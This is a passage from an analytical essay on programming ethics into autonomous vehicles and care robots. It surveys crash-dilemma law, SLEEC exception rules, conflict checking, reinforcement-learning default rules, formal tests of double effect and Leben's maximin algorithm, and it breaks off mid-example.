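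Kirchmair rejects the comparison with shooting down a hijacked plane, because that kills the passengers for certain, whereas a car's software compares chances of avoiding harm. He prefers *Finogenov*, a case about a siege in a Moscow theatre where security forces used a gas that endangered the hostages as well as the terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights found that this use of the gas did not violate the right to life, because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages. This weakens his comparison considerably, because a pedestrian on the pavement gains nothing from the swerve that hits him.

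Kirchmair explains why the swerve could still be fair to the person it kills by imagining road users before the accident, behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows which group they will belong to. If I am equally likely to be any of the four people, my chance of dying is three in four if the car stays in its lane and one in four if it swerves, so I would choose the rule that protects the larger group.

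The opposing view rests on Article 1 of Germany's Basic Law, which makes human dignity inviolable. Most German legal scholars take it to forbid offsetting lives against each other. On this Kantian view, people's worth cannot be added up, and a state that directs a car at one person to save others uses him as a means. In Austria, the lawyer Iris Eisenberger similarly argues that an algorithm may not include the option of killing the fewest people.

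The veil of ignorance does not fully answer this. Even if I would have accepted a rule, I did not actually accept it, and the equal chances are an assumption. Someone who usually walks alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who walks with a family. A rule based on numbers might make both safer, but not equally, and the Commission's argument about unidentified victims required an equal reduction in risk.

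The dignity view is also hard to maintain as the number of lives at stake grows. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, suspects that people can treat one life as equal to any number of others only while the decisions remain "textbook fictions". Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 neither forbids nor requires counting lives, and that the duty to protect life may favour the larger group. He argues more convincingly for leaving the decision to legislators than for the rule they should adopt.

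### The EU, Britain, the UN and China

An expert group appointed by the European Commission reported in September 2020. Kirchmair writes that the group thought it would be technically difficult to make a car switch from ordinary risk minimisation to special rules for dilemmas. It therefore offered no fixed solution and wanted the public to help find one. This is a good technical point, because a car's estimates of danger change continuously and there may be no clear moment when a dilemma begins. The recommendations were only advice, though engineers have since based a motion planner on them.

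The EU's binding rules are in an August 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles. Like German law, it forbids weighting people by personal characteristics or ranking those outside the car below those inside. It also provides that a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take the vulnerability of road users into account. The regulation has no explicit rule on the number of people at risk, although Kirchmair notes that its duty to minimise risks could mean steering towards the smaller group.

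Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The transport minister, Simon Lightwood, announced the consultation to Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government had already laid regulations in April for a permit scheme for driverless passenger services, which Lightwood announced in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026).

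None of the draft's ten principles covers choosing between victims. Under principle 6, vehicles should minimise risk to occupants and other road users, avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and minimise potential harm when a risk does occur. The part about groups could matter more than a rule for dilemmas. It would count against software that protected car occupants by passing too close to cyclists. Regulators could detect this pattern from a year's accident records even if no single manoeuvre looked wrong.

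The "careful and competent driver" standard is less useful when harm is unavoidable, because driving tests do not cover which person to hit. Under Principle 7, vehicles should also be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. This could mean leaving them more room in ordinary driving, which seems sensible, but it could also mean steering away from a child and towards an adult in an unavoidable crash, which German law forbids. The British draft does not distinguish between these situations.

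A UN agency adopted a global regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June, effective from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that makers must have audited safety management, test their systems credibly, monitor them in service and show that they pose no unreasonable risk. The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver, and none of these requirements specifies whom a car should hit.

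A companion regulation, still in draft, is meant for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and the parties have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so the draft cannot count as adopted before late January 2027.

China helped write the global regulation and is preparing its own mandatory standards. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), these will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 cars, which need a human ready to take over, and Level 4 cars, which do not. An article on the state-run site China.org.cn, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), reported in June that the national standard was complete and awaiting approval. The article describes safety baselines for each level of automation, training to keep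 users from relying too much on the systems, and standard test scenarios. Like the German rule 5, all of these measures aim to prevent accidents.

### State, maker or owner

Where the law sets no rule, the maker decides. Kirchmair objects that companies and private individuals have no right to make life-or-death decisions outside an emergency. He also doubts that makers will volunteer a policy, because explaining whom a car will hit does not help sales. Lütge suggests that a neutral body should keep a catalogue of scenarios with generally accepted standards, and could test cars against it before they go on sale. This would at least prevent two makers from programming opposite responses to the same scenario, but someone would still have to write the standards.

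In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed leaving the choice to the car's user. Their knob runs from "altruist", where the car favours other people, through "impartial", where everyone has equal weight, to "egoist", where it favours its passengers. The car combines this setting with the probability of harm to each side. Their reasoning is partly that a driver who saves his own life by harming someone else may be able to plead necessity, but a programmer cannot, because he is in no danger. The Commission worried about programmers deciding for drivers, and the knob addresses this more directly than rule 8 does, because it returns the choice to the person whose life is at stake.

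Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, reply that free choice would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one owner's yearly risk of death per 100,000.

| Owner's setting | Everyone else minimises total harm | Everyone else protects passengers |
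|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | 2 | 4 |
| Protect passengers | 1 | 3 |

An owner lowers his own risk by setting his car to protect its passengers, whatever other owners do. If every owner does this, everyone's risk is 3, when it could have been 2. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting that minimises harm for all, and that this is in each person's own interest.

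The argument is valid if the risks have this structure, which is an empirical question. If cars hardly ever have to trade a passenger's safety against someone else's, the difference between 2 and 3 almost disappears. The case for a mandatory setting would then rest mainly on fairness to pedestrians, who cannot choose a setting.

German and EU law have ruled out the egoist end of the knob. The altruist end may still be lawful for someone travelling alone, but a parent who chose it would also be choosing for a child in the back seat. The proposal also assumes that the car's owner rides in it. In 2021, the German government expected that private citizens would not own driverless cars for the foreseeable future. If a taxi company owns the car and sets the knob, it is not risking its own life, so it cannot plead necessity, just as the programmer could not.

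## Written rules with exceptions and priorities

Legislators write for people, who usually notice when a rule does not fit a case. A machine does not, so its makers also have to write down the exceptions. Without exceptions, rules of the form "if this happens, you must do that" fail quickly. Suppose a robot that helps people dress has two rules: open the curtains if the user asks, and keep them closed if the user is undressed. Both are reasonable, but if an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it cannot obey both.

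Ranking privacy above obedience would settle this case but cause problems in others, because the right order of two duties often depends on the circumstances. A defeasible rule is more flexible because it holds unless a stated exception or a stronger rule applies. Some researchers have built machines by writing exceptions into each rule, while others have kept the rules short and ranked them.

### A rule about curtains

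The curtain example comes from *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for writing SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. The method starts with broad principles such as autonomy and privacy. A robot can't carry out "autonomy", so users, carers, lawyers and developers look for a concrete stand-in, such as following the user's instructions, and match it to something the robot can do, such as recognising speech and working the curtains. This gives them a trigger (the user asks) and a required response (open the curtains).

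They then look for principles that the rule might damage. Open curtains expose an undressed person, so they add an exception. The exception protects privacy at the expense of autonomy, and a refusal may upset the user badly, so they add another. The finished rule is, in substance:

- **When** the user asks for the curtains to be opened, **then** open them,
- **unless** the user is undressed, in which case keep them closed and explain why,
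- **unless** the user is highly distressed, in which case open them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated this into logic that ordinary software can run. They point out that "unless" means less than people tend to assume. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not settle what she does in Rome, where she might still join remotely. That is why each exception needs an "in which case". Let *a* mean that the user has asked, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. The rule becomes

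*a* and *d* → open

*a* and not *d* and not *h* → keep closed, and explain

*a* and not *d* and *h* → open

Suppose a resident who is undressed but calm asks the robot to open the curtains. Only the middle line applies, so the robot leaves them closed and tells her why. If she is undressed and highly distressed, both exceptions apply. By convention, the last applicable exception takes priority, so the robot opens the curtains.

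Researchers disagree about what "applicable" means here. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the last exception whose condition is true, regardless of the earlier ones. Troquard and colleagues apply a later exception only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are also true. The curtain rule gives the same answers on both readings, but many rules do not. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that coaches patients with diabetes through exercises at a rehabilitation centre. If a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. This rule has three exceptions, in order: if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages him; if it has already encouraged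 him, it asks what he wants; and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse. The table applies both readings to a patient who has hurt himself.

| Injured patient | Later exceptions depend on earlier ones | Last true exception decides |
|---|---|---|
| Did all his repetitions | Show the next exercise | Suspend, alert the nurse |
| Did too few, not yet encouraged | Encourage him | Suspend, alert the nurse |
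| Did too few, already encouraged | Suspend, alert the nurse | Suspend, alert the nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues use the stricter reading from the left-hand column. They ordered the exceptions so that the robot would not stop a session when a patient merely lacked motivation, and they leave severe injuries to the robot's ordinary control software. That division is defensible. But the main attraction of SLEEC rules is that nurses and lawyers can read them, and a nurse who read this one would surely expect the robot to call her for any injured patient.

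### Finding clashes before the robot runs

Clashes are harder to see when they depend on timing. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Suppose somebody falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The alarm then requires the robot to call by the third minute, but the person's refusal forbids a call before the fourth.

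Software can search for such cases. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, treat a rule set as a description of permitted timelines, where a timeline records which events occur, when they occur and which conditions hold. Write L(R) for the set of timelines that obey every rule in R. Then

rule r can never be obeyed once triggered if L(R) contains no timeline that triggers r

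rule r is redundant if L(R without r) contains no timeline that breaks r

A rule that a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request conflicts with a rule that it must not open them for 40 minutes after the request. The 30-minute rule is redundant if other rules already make the robot signal as soon as it gets the request and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. If the 20-minute limit is raised to 40, the 30-minute rule is no longer redundant.

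The conflict in the smoke alarm case is harder to spot because each rule can be obeyed most of the time. To find it, the software looks for a past in which the robot has broken no rule but after which it must break one in every possible future. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends first fixing the rules that always conflict and leaving redundancies until last, because these do the least harm and depend on how the conflicts are resolved.

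A rule set can also be consistent and still defeat its own purpose. If the home-care robot may not call an ambulance without the person's assent, it can never call one for unconscious people, who need it most. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by limiting the exception to people who are responsive and do not assent. The robot must then also be able to ask whether the person is all right and recognise when there is no answer.

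Their repair for the smoke alarm is less convincing. They shorten the ban on calling from four minutes to one. This removes the clash, but when a person has fallen and refuses help, his refusal is now protected for only one minute, even if there is no smoke. An exception for smoke would have removed the clash without weakening that protection in other cases. Both repairs make the rules consistent, so the checker cannot be used to choose between them.

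Feng and colleagues tried their checker in nine case studies, including care robots, drones that look for diseased trees and robots that work beside people in factories. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, in which the teams found 62 problems, or about one for every four rules. The rule sets were small and their writers were trying to get them right, so this is a strong argument for checking. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) reports that a second solver gave different answers on some SLEEC problems, which exposed errors in how the checker itself translated rules into logic.

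Some conflicts arise only when a person changes their mind. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that tracks patients' vital signs outdoors. If a new consent setting takes effect during tracking, the system is no longer allowed to continue, but stopping would violate its monitoring goal. The controller gets stuck, whereas a person would probably stop tracking.

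A robot may break its rules even when they are consistent, so engineers can also check a model of the robot against them. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025) includes this step in its framework. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers have let the robot finish its current job before it responds to an emergency. The checking software produces a timeline in which someone falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the call for help goes out after five minutes instead of four.

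### Horty's default rules and an agent that learns them

Long chains of "unless" are awkward to maintain, and nobody can finish them. Townsend and colleagues cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could even formulate a rule with all its exceptions built in. Horty's alternative keeps each rule short and puts the priorities between rules. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, uses his approach for a robot that must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about on the bridge and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot has two default rules:

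someone is in the water → rescue them

someone is on the bridge → do not push them off

Each rule treats a fact as a reason for an obligation. The robot identifies the rules whose facts are true and must meet all their obligations. If two obligations conflict, the rule with higher priority overrides the other, but only on that occasion. Designers can add a new rule without rewriting the old ones.

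If two rules conflict and neither has priority, the result depends on the version of the logic. Townsend and colleagues note that some versions allow the conflict to remain unresolved and others do not. An engineer who picks a version therefore takes a position, perhaps unknowingly, on whether strict moral dilemmas exist.

Dargasz combines this reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Developers commonly try to make such agents behave well by rewarding good outcomes, which Dargasz argues tends to build in consequentialism. Dargasz's design keeps the agent's reward, which it earns for delivering packages, separate from a reasoning unit that infers the agent's obligations from the morally relevant facts.

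Other components then make the agent comply. The duty not to push people is a constraint, and a technique called shielding can enforce it by blocking any move that would violate it. Shielding cannot produce a rescue, because a rescue takes a series of moves towards the right place. Dargasz therefore treats rescue as a separate task and trains a neural network to carry it out while the delivery waits.

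The agent has to learn the right rules. At first it may walk past a drowning person because no rule makes drowning a reason to act. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. It also learns priorities from feedback on cases where two obligations clashed.

Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, including some with random events and a larger one. The agent learned to infer its obligations from feedback and acted on them. Dargasz also compared it with an agent that treats moral conduct as a second kind of reward, and found the results promising for the reason-based design. The tests also revealed shortcomings in the architecture and the prototype. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments do not show how the agent would cope with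 people who disagree or change their minds.

One weakness Dargasz discusses is that the reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities. It treats a person as either on the bridge or not, and it gives the rule about pushing the same priority whether a collision would almost certainly or hardly ever knock him into the water.

In another example from the thesis, an agent that has learned to rank rescue above not pushing pushes someone off the bridge to reach a person who is drowning. Dargasz calls the reasoning arguably sound and the action morally justifiable. Foot would have disagreed, because the agent injures one person to aid another and does not even save a larger number, unless it can get back in time to rescue both. The architecture can make an agent follow its priorities, but it does not prevent those priorities from being bad.

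### Filtering and correcting actions at run time

The idea of a shield is older than this work. An early example is Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots, a filter between the software that proposes a lethal action and the weapon that would carry it out. When the governor blocks a proposal, the robot holds fire. Even a simple constraint such as "do not fire on a hospital" works only if the robot can identify the hospital.

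A robot in a care home often does wrong by failing to act, so a filter that only suppresses actions would be of little use there. De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcer for their rehabilitation robot that can also order actions. One component translates sensor readings into the conditions in the rules. For example, 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm". Another works out which obligations follow, and a third turns those obligations into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned. The rules are in a separate file, so staff can replace them while the robot is running.

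In one of the nine rules, a patient who cares about privacy wants the door closed during training, but the room is too warm. The robot asks him for permission to keep the door open. If he agrees, the session starts. If he refuses, the robot closes the door and alerts the nurse instead of starting a session that could be dangerous. The robot can resolve the conflict by asking because there is time and the patient can answer.

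The team generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer returned the expected obligations in every one. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. A care robot can easily tolerate this delay, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about a metre in the average time. The team also ran 5,500 tests on 110 artificial rule sets. Rule evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This growth matters little at present, because the largest published rule set they used for comparison has 39 rules, and evaluating an artificial set of similar size took about 15 milliseconds.

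The perfect score shows that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the same interpretation of the rules that the enforcer uses. An injured patient who had finished his repetitions would be shown the next exercise, and the test would count this as correct. The test program also supplied the conditions directly, so no camera had to recognise them. In a separate demonstration, a humanoid robot called ARI carried out the exercise rule correctly, but this prototype did not yet handle time limits.

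### When a norm applies by degree

The curtain rule depends on whether the user is "undressed" and "highly distressed". Neither term has a sharp boundary, but the robot must decide whether each applies before it can start reasoning with the rule. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

For clothing, the user gives each type of garment a score and sets a threshold, such as 0.8, for being dressed. For example, a sock scores 0.12 and a hat 0.11, so a person wearing only socks and a hat scores 0.23 and counts as undressed. A dress scores 1 and is enough by itself. Extra pairs of socks add nothing, because only the highest score within a type of garment counts. This part of the design is appealing because it lets the user decide what counts as being dressed.

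Distress is more complicated. The robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and works out how far each reading belongs to categories such as "medium" and "high". Every combination of categories points to low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A combination's weight *w* is the degree to which its worst-fitting reading belongs to it, and the final score is the weighted average

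D* = Σ *w*ᵢDᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

In the worked example, the score is 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold for high distress at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

They explain that a score above 0.6 means that high distress dominates. Their formula does not quite support this. If only medium and high combinations contribute, equal weights give (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65, so a score of 0.635 means that medium distress weighed slightly more. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would have kept the curtains closed for the same woman with the same pulse. Fuzzy logic handles borderline cases more smoothly than a yes-or-no test, but the robot must still open the curtains or leave them shut, and someone has to choose the threshold.

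The measurements raise a larger problem. For a 40-year-old, the design treats a heart rate of 90 to 153 beats a minute as medium. Those figures are 50% and 85% of 180, a common estimate of the maximum heart rate at that age, and fitness guides use them as targets for exercise. A pulse of 150 is high for somebody sitting in a chair. The signs are also ambiguous, because a fever or a flight of stairs can raise the pulse of a person who does not care about the curtains. Townsend and colleagues' robot would also look for distress in speech and facial expressions, which should help, though people differ in how they show it. Assadi and Inverardi present one worked example and no trial with users, so the accuracy of the distress score is unknown.

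Misjudging a person's distress can reverse the moral outcome even when the robot applies its rules correctly. If the robot mistakes a calm, undressed woman for a highly distressed one, it exposes her to view from the street. If it misses real distress, it refuses her request and explains why, which may make things worse.

### Who sets the priorities, and what happens in a gap

Townsend and colleagues do not rank their principles in advance. The people consulted judge which principle matters most in a given setting, and they may not agree. Even then, the consultation is supposed to make the result legitimate. Calinescu and colleagues add that developers should be ready to cancel a robot if the disagreement or a missing ability cannot be overcome. This is good advice, but a company that has already paid for the robot may be reluctant to follow it.

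In practice the consultation can be narrow. De Sanctis and colleagues validated their rules with four experts, all computing researchers who had published on SLEEC methods. The experts improved the rules, for instance by adding the request for permission about the door. The group included no patients or nurses, although the rules determine when a patient may eat and when the nurse has to come.

The choice of whom to consult could affect a rule. Under the curtain rule, the machine opens the curtains for a highly distressed woman but refuses a calm one who knows she is undressed and wants some daylight anyway. A user might well have asked for another exception for anyone who hears the warning and repeats the request. The current rule also gives residents a reason to become upset. Some systems instead infer priorities from experts' verdicts on example cases, but this still leaves open whose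 verdicts to use.

Townsend and colleagues accept that no group of people will think of everything, and they propose to stop adding exceptions when further work no longer increases confidence in the rule. But a robot usually has no way to detect that a case is unforeseen, and if no rule applies, it continues with its task. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rule set is complete and define a system as respecting ethics when no rule is triggered. They recognise that an incomplete set can let the robot behave unacceptably, but the enforcer cannot detect this when it happens. Dargasz's agent can learn a missing rule, but only after a judge has seen it fail, which is a poor safeguard when someone could drown in the first failure.

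Exceptions and priorities work best when the conflicting duties differ in a way that a sensor can detect and a wrong choice can be corrected. For example, a robot that wrongly opens the curtains can close them again. They help less when harm is unavoidable. If there is a pedestrian on every path, the designer cannot complete the rule "Do not hit pedestrians, unless..." without first deciding what would make one collision more acceptable than another. The condition might be the number of people, the risk to each, or, as in the doctrine of double effect, whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The designer can write any of these conditions into the rule, but the rule format gives no reason to prefer one.

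## Moral theories turned into tests of permissibility

A moral theory is supposed to provide a reason to prefer one exception to another, which the rule format lacks. Several research groups have therefore written software that tests each available action against a whole principle, such as utilitarianism or the doctrine of double effect. The software returns "permissible" or "forbidden" and can usually identify the condition that an action failed.

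### What the software needs as input

HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, is a library of such tests. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe each situation with five kinds of input. For a bystander who can turn a trolley away from five people and onto one man, these are:

| Input | In the trolley case |
|---|---|
| Actions | *a*: throw the switch; *r*: refrain |
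| Consequences | *m*: the man dies; *f*: the five die |
| Causal links | *m* happens if *a*; *f* happens if not *a* |
| Intentions | Whoever does *a* intends that *f* not happen |
| Values | *m* = −1 and *f* = −5; avoiding them = +1 and +5 |

In HERA's models, every consequence is either true or false, with no probabilities. HERA identifies causes with a but-for test, under which one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. The software switches the first event off, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether the second event still occurs. A person has to build each model by hand, which Lindner and colleagues list as one of the limitations of their approach.

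### The conditions of double effect

The full doctrine of double effect has other conditions besides the ban on using harm as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, independently formalised it in the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about what is true when. They added operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. The table compares the two versions.

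| Condition | HERA | Event calculus |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not wrong in itself | The act's own value is at least 0 | The software cannot derive a prohibition on the act |
| The agent does not intend the harm | No intended consequence has a negative value | The software cannot derive an intention to bring about a bad effect |
| The agent intends some good | At least one intended consequence has a positive value | The agent intends at least one good effect |
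| The harm is not a means to the good | No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one | The good effect would still occur without the people or things involved in the harm |
| The good outweighs the harm | The values of the act's direct consequences add up to more than 0 | The net value up to a chosen time exceeds a threshold, γ |
| The agent would rather not have to act | Not included | Stated, but not yet formalised |

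The fifth condition traditionally requires a proportionately serious reason. HERA's version is weaker, because an act that kills 100 people as a side effect of saving 101 would pass. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord can require a bigger margin by raising γ, but the doctrine does not specify how big it should be.

### Diverting the trolley and pushing the man

In the footbridge case, *a* stands for pushing the man into the trolley's path. He dies if he is pushed, and the five die if he does not die. The values stay the same.

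Act utilitarianism permits only the action with the best total. Diverting the trolley scores −1 + 5 = 4, and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4. Pushing the man gives exactly the same sums, so the theory requires both acts. Intentions and causal routes make no difference to it, but values and probabilities do. If the man's body would stop the trolley with probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is

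push: 1 + 5(1 − *p*) = 6 − 5*p*

refrain: 5

Pushing is therefore worse if *p* is below one in five. Neither HERA's basic models nor the event-calculus version can represent that probability.

Double effect permits diverting the trolley but forbids pushing the man. Throwing the switch is harmless in itself, and the bystander intends only to save the five. To test whether the man's death is a means of saving them, the software switches off his death, *m*, while leaving the trolley diverted. The five still live, so his death is a side effect, and the total of 4 satisfies the last condition. In the pushing case, the five die when the software switches off the man's death, because the model makes their survival depend on it. His death is therefore a means, which double effect does not allow.

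A rule against killing could forbid any act that is a but-for cause of a death. It then forbids both diverting and pushing but allows the bystander to refrain, because *f* depends on the absence of *a* and HERA does not count refraining as a cause. To represent Foot's driver instead of a bystander, the modeller could change one line of the model so that *f* depends on *r*, on the ground that the driver kills the five if he stays on course. The rule would then forbid every option.

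| Principle | Divert | Push | Input that can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Required | Required | Values, or the chance that the act works |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Intentions for diverting; the causal route for pushing |
| Rule against killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | What counts as causing a death |

HERA's verdict against pushing depends on how the modeller describes the events. Arguably, the man's body stops the trolley, not his death. Suppose the modeller adds an event, "the trolley hits him", which causes both his death and the rescue of the five. If the software then switches off only his death, the trolley still hits him and the five still live. His death therefore no longer counts as a means, and HERA's test permits the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A modeller who notices the problem can restore the ban by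 giving a negative value to being hit by a trolley.

The event-calculus test avoids this problem by removing the man from the scenario instead of removing his death. Without him, nothing stops the trolley, so the harm to him counts as a means however finely the modeller divides the events. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran both cases with two people on the main track and a threshold of 0.5, counting each death as −1. Diverting met all the conditions they had formalised, and pushing failed only the condition about means. Simulating and checking the diversion took more than 1.5 seconds, which would be too slow for a car about to crash.

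Their test has trouble when the harm and the benefit affect the same person, and they admit that it becomes less intuitive in such cases. For example, a drug might save a patient's life but leave her deaf. Without the patient there is nobody to save, so the test would apparently treat her deafness as a means to her survival and forbid the drug. A care robot would face such choices far more often than trolley problems.

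Intentions are a problem for both systems. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so only the other complies with double effect. An observer who saw only the crashes could not tell the two apart. Software also cannot infer intentions from an agent's values alone, because people value many things they do not intend to bring about, such as winning a million dollars. In the trolley simulation, the programmers supplied an obligation to save the two people, and the program derives its intention from that. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering has no such stated obligation to inspect, so nobody could verify that it complied with the doctrine.

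### A lying robot, a sinking boat and a burning house

HERA gives a sensible answer in one care-home case. A robot gets the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't, and he becomes healthier. Utilitarianism permits the lie, but double effect forbids it because his false belief is the means by which he becomes healthy. HERA's prototype robot, IMMANUEL, can explain this in a sentence, so a carer could disagree with a particular premise instead of with a score.

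The boat case is more troubling. An overloaded boat is about to sink with four people in it, and throwing the biggest one into the sea would save the other three. HERA's version of double effect permits this because the man would drown even if the crew did nothing, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. By the same reasoning, nothing a robot does to someone who is about to die anyway counts as killing him, however violent it is. Lindner and colleagues note that more elaborate definitions of causation exist but treat the complication as irrelevant to their paper. The boat case suggests that it matters.

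Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report an unexpected and unwanted result from Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. They modelled a smart home that is on fire in the dark and can turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. They gave the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. The system rejected evacuation. People needed the light to see their way out, so a slightly bad consequence was the means to a good one, which the doctrine of double effect forbids regardless of the total value.

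The developers of Juno could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect. This seems right, and it would solve a second problem they do not mention. Their model lists the lights being on as an intended consequence with a negative value, so the plan also breaks the condition about intentions. They argue that each line of the model looked like common sense and that many people signing off such a model would have missed the fault.

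### Leben's crash algorithm

Double effect gives little guidance to a car that will hit somebody whichever way it steers, because neither collision is a means to anything. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Leben (2017) proposes a procedure that ignores causes and intentions. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then applies the maximin rule, which Leben thinks self-interested people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. In a later book, *Ethics for Robots*, he extends the idea to other machines, including rescue drones.

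In *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), the philosopher John Danaher works through a case in which a car with one passenger can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall. He gives survival figures from which the expected deaths can be calculated.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
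| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The algorithm takes the lowest figure in each row, 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, and chooses the row with the higher one. The car therefore brakes, although this will probably kill four people instead of one. If these two figures were swapped, it would swerve. With the original figures, it would still brake if there were forty pedestrians.

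Danaher also reports the worry that the rule rewards people for being fragile, because the person with the worst chance of surviving determines what the car does. He thinks the incentive is weak, since precautions help in every other kind of accident. Leben responds to the charge that the rule is counterintuitive by arguing that any moral rule, followed consistently, will produce some counterintuitive results. That is true, but it does not help anyone choose between maximin and its rivals.

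The philosopher Geoff Keeling attacks the foundations of Leben's proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Rawls's theory is about how a society distributes basic goods. Survival may be such a good, but it is not obvious that a probability of survival is one, so Leben's parties are choosing between gambles. Keeling then draws on a standard axiom of rational choice. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then a gamble on the first with a small enough chance of the third is still better than the second. Most people accept such a gamble when they cross a road to buy something, despite the small chance of being killed.

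Maximin violates the axiom. Suppose a car is heading for ten people and has two options:

hit the whole group: all ten have a 0.50 chance of survival

hit one of them: he has a 0.49 chance and the other nine have 0.99

Maximin selects the first option because its lowest chance of survival is 0.50, compared with 0.49 under the second. But someone who was equally likely to be any of the ten people would have a (9 × 0.99 + 0.49) / 10 = 0.94 chance of surviving under the second option. With a thousand people instead of ten, the chance of being the unlucky one would be one in a thousand, and maximin would still require hitting the whole group. A self-interested person would probably not agree to that.

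According to *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Rawls rejected maximin as a rule for choices where the probabilities are known, and he did not require the people behind the veil of ignorance to use it. Leben could still defend maximin directly, as a way of giving priority to whoever is worst off, but he would then have to give up the claim that self-interest leads to it.

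Hübner and White raise a further objection in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018), arguing that maximin and minimising total harm both ignore the difference between people who are involved in an accident and people who are not. A table of survival chances does not show, for example, whether someone was standing safely on the pavement.

### Drawing lots

Maximin often produces ties. Leben's procedure breaks them by setting aside the worst figures and comparing the next-worst. If the tie persists, the car chooses at random. A small detail of this step matters a great deal. Suppose a car must hit either one person or three, and anyone it hits has a 0.20 chance of survival while everyone else has a 0.99 chance.

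hit one: 0.20, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99

hit three: 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.99

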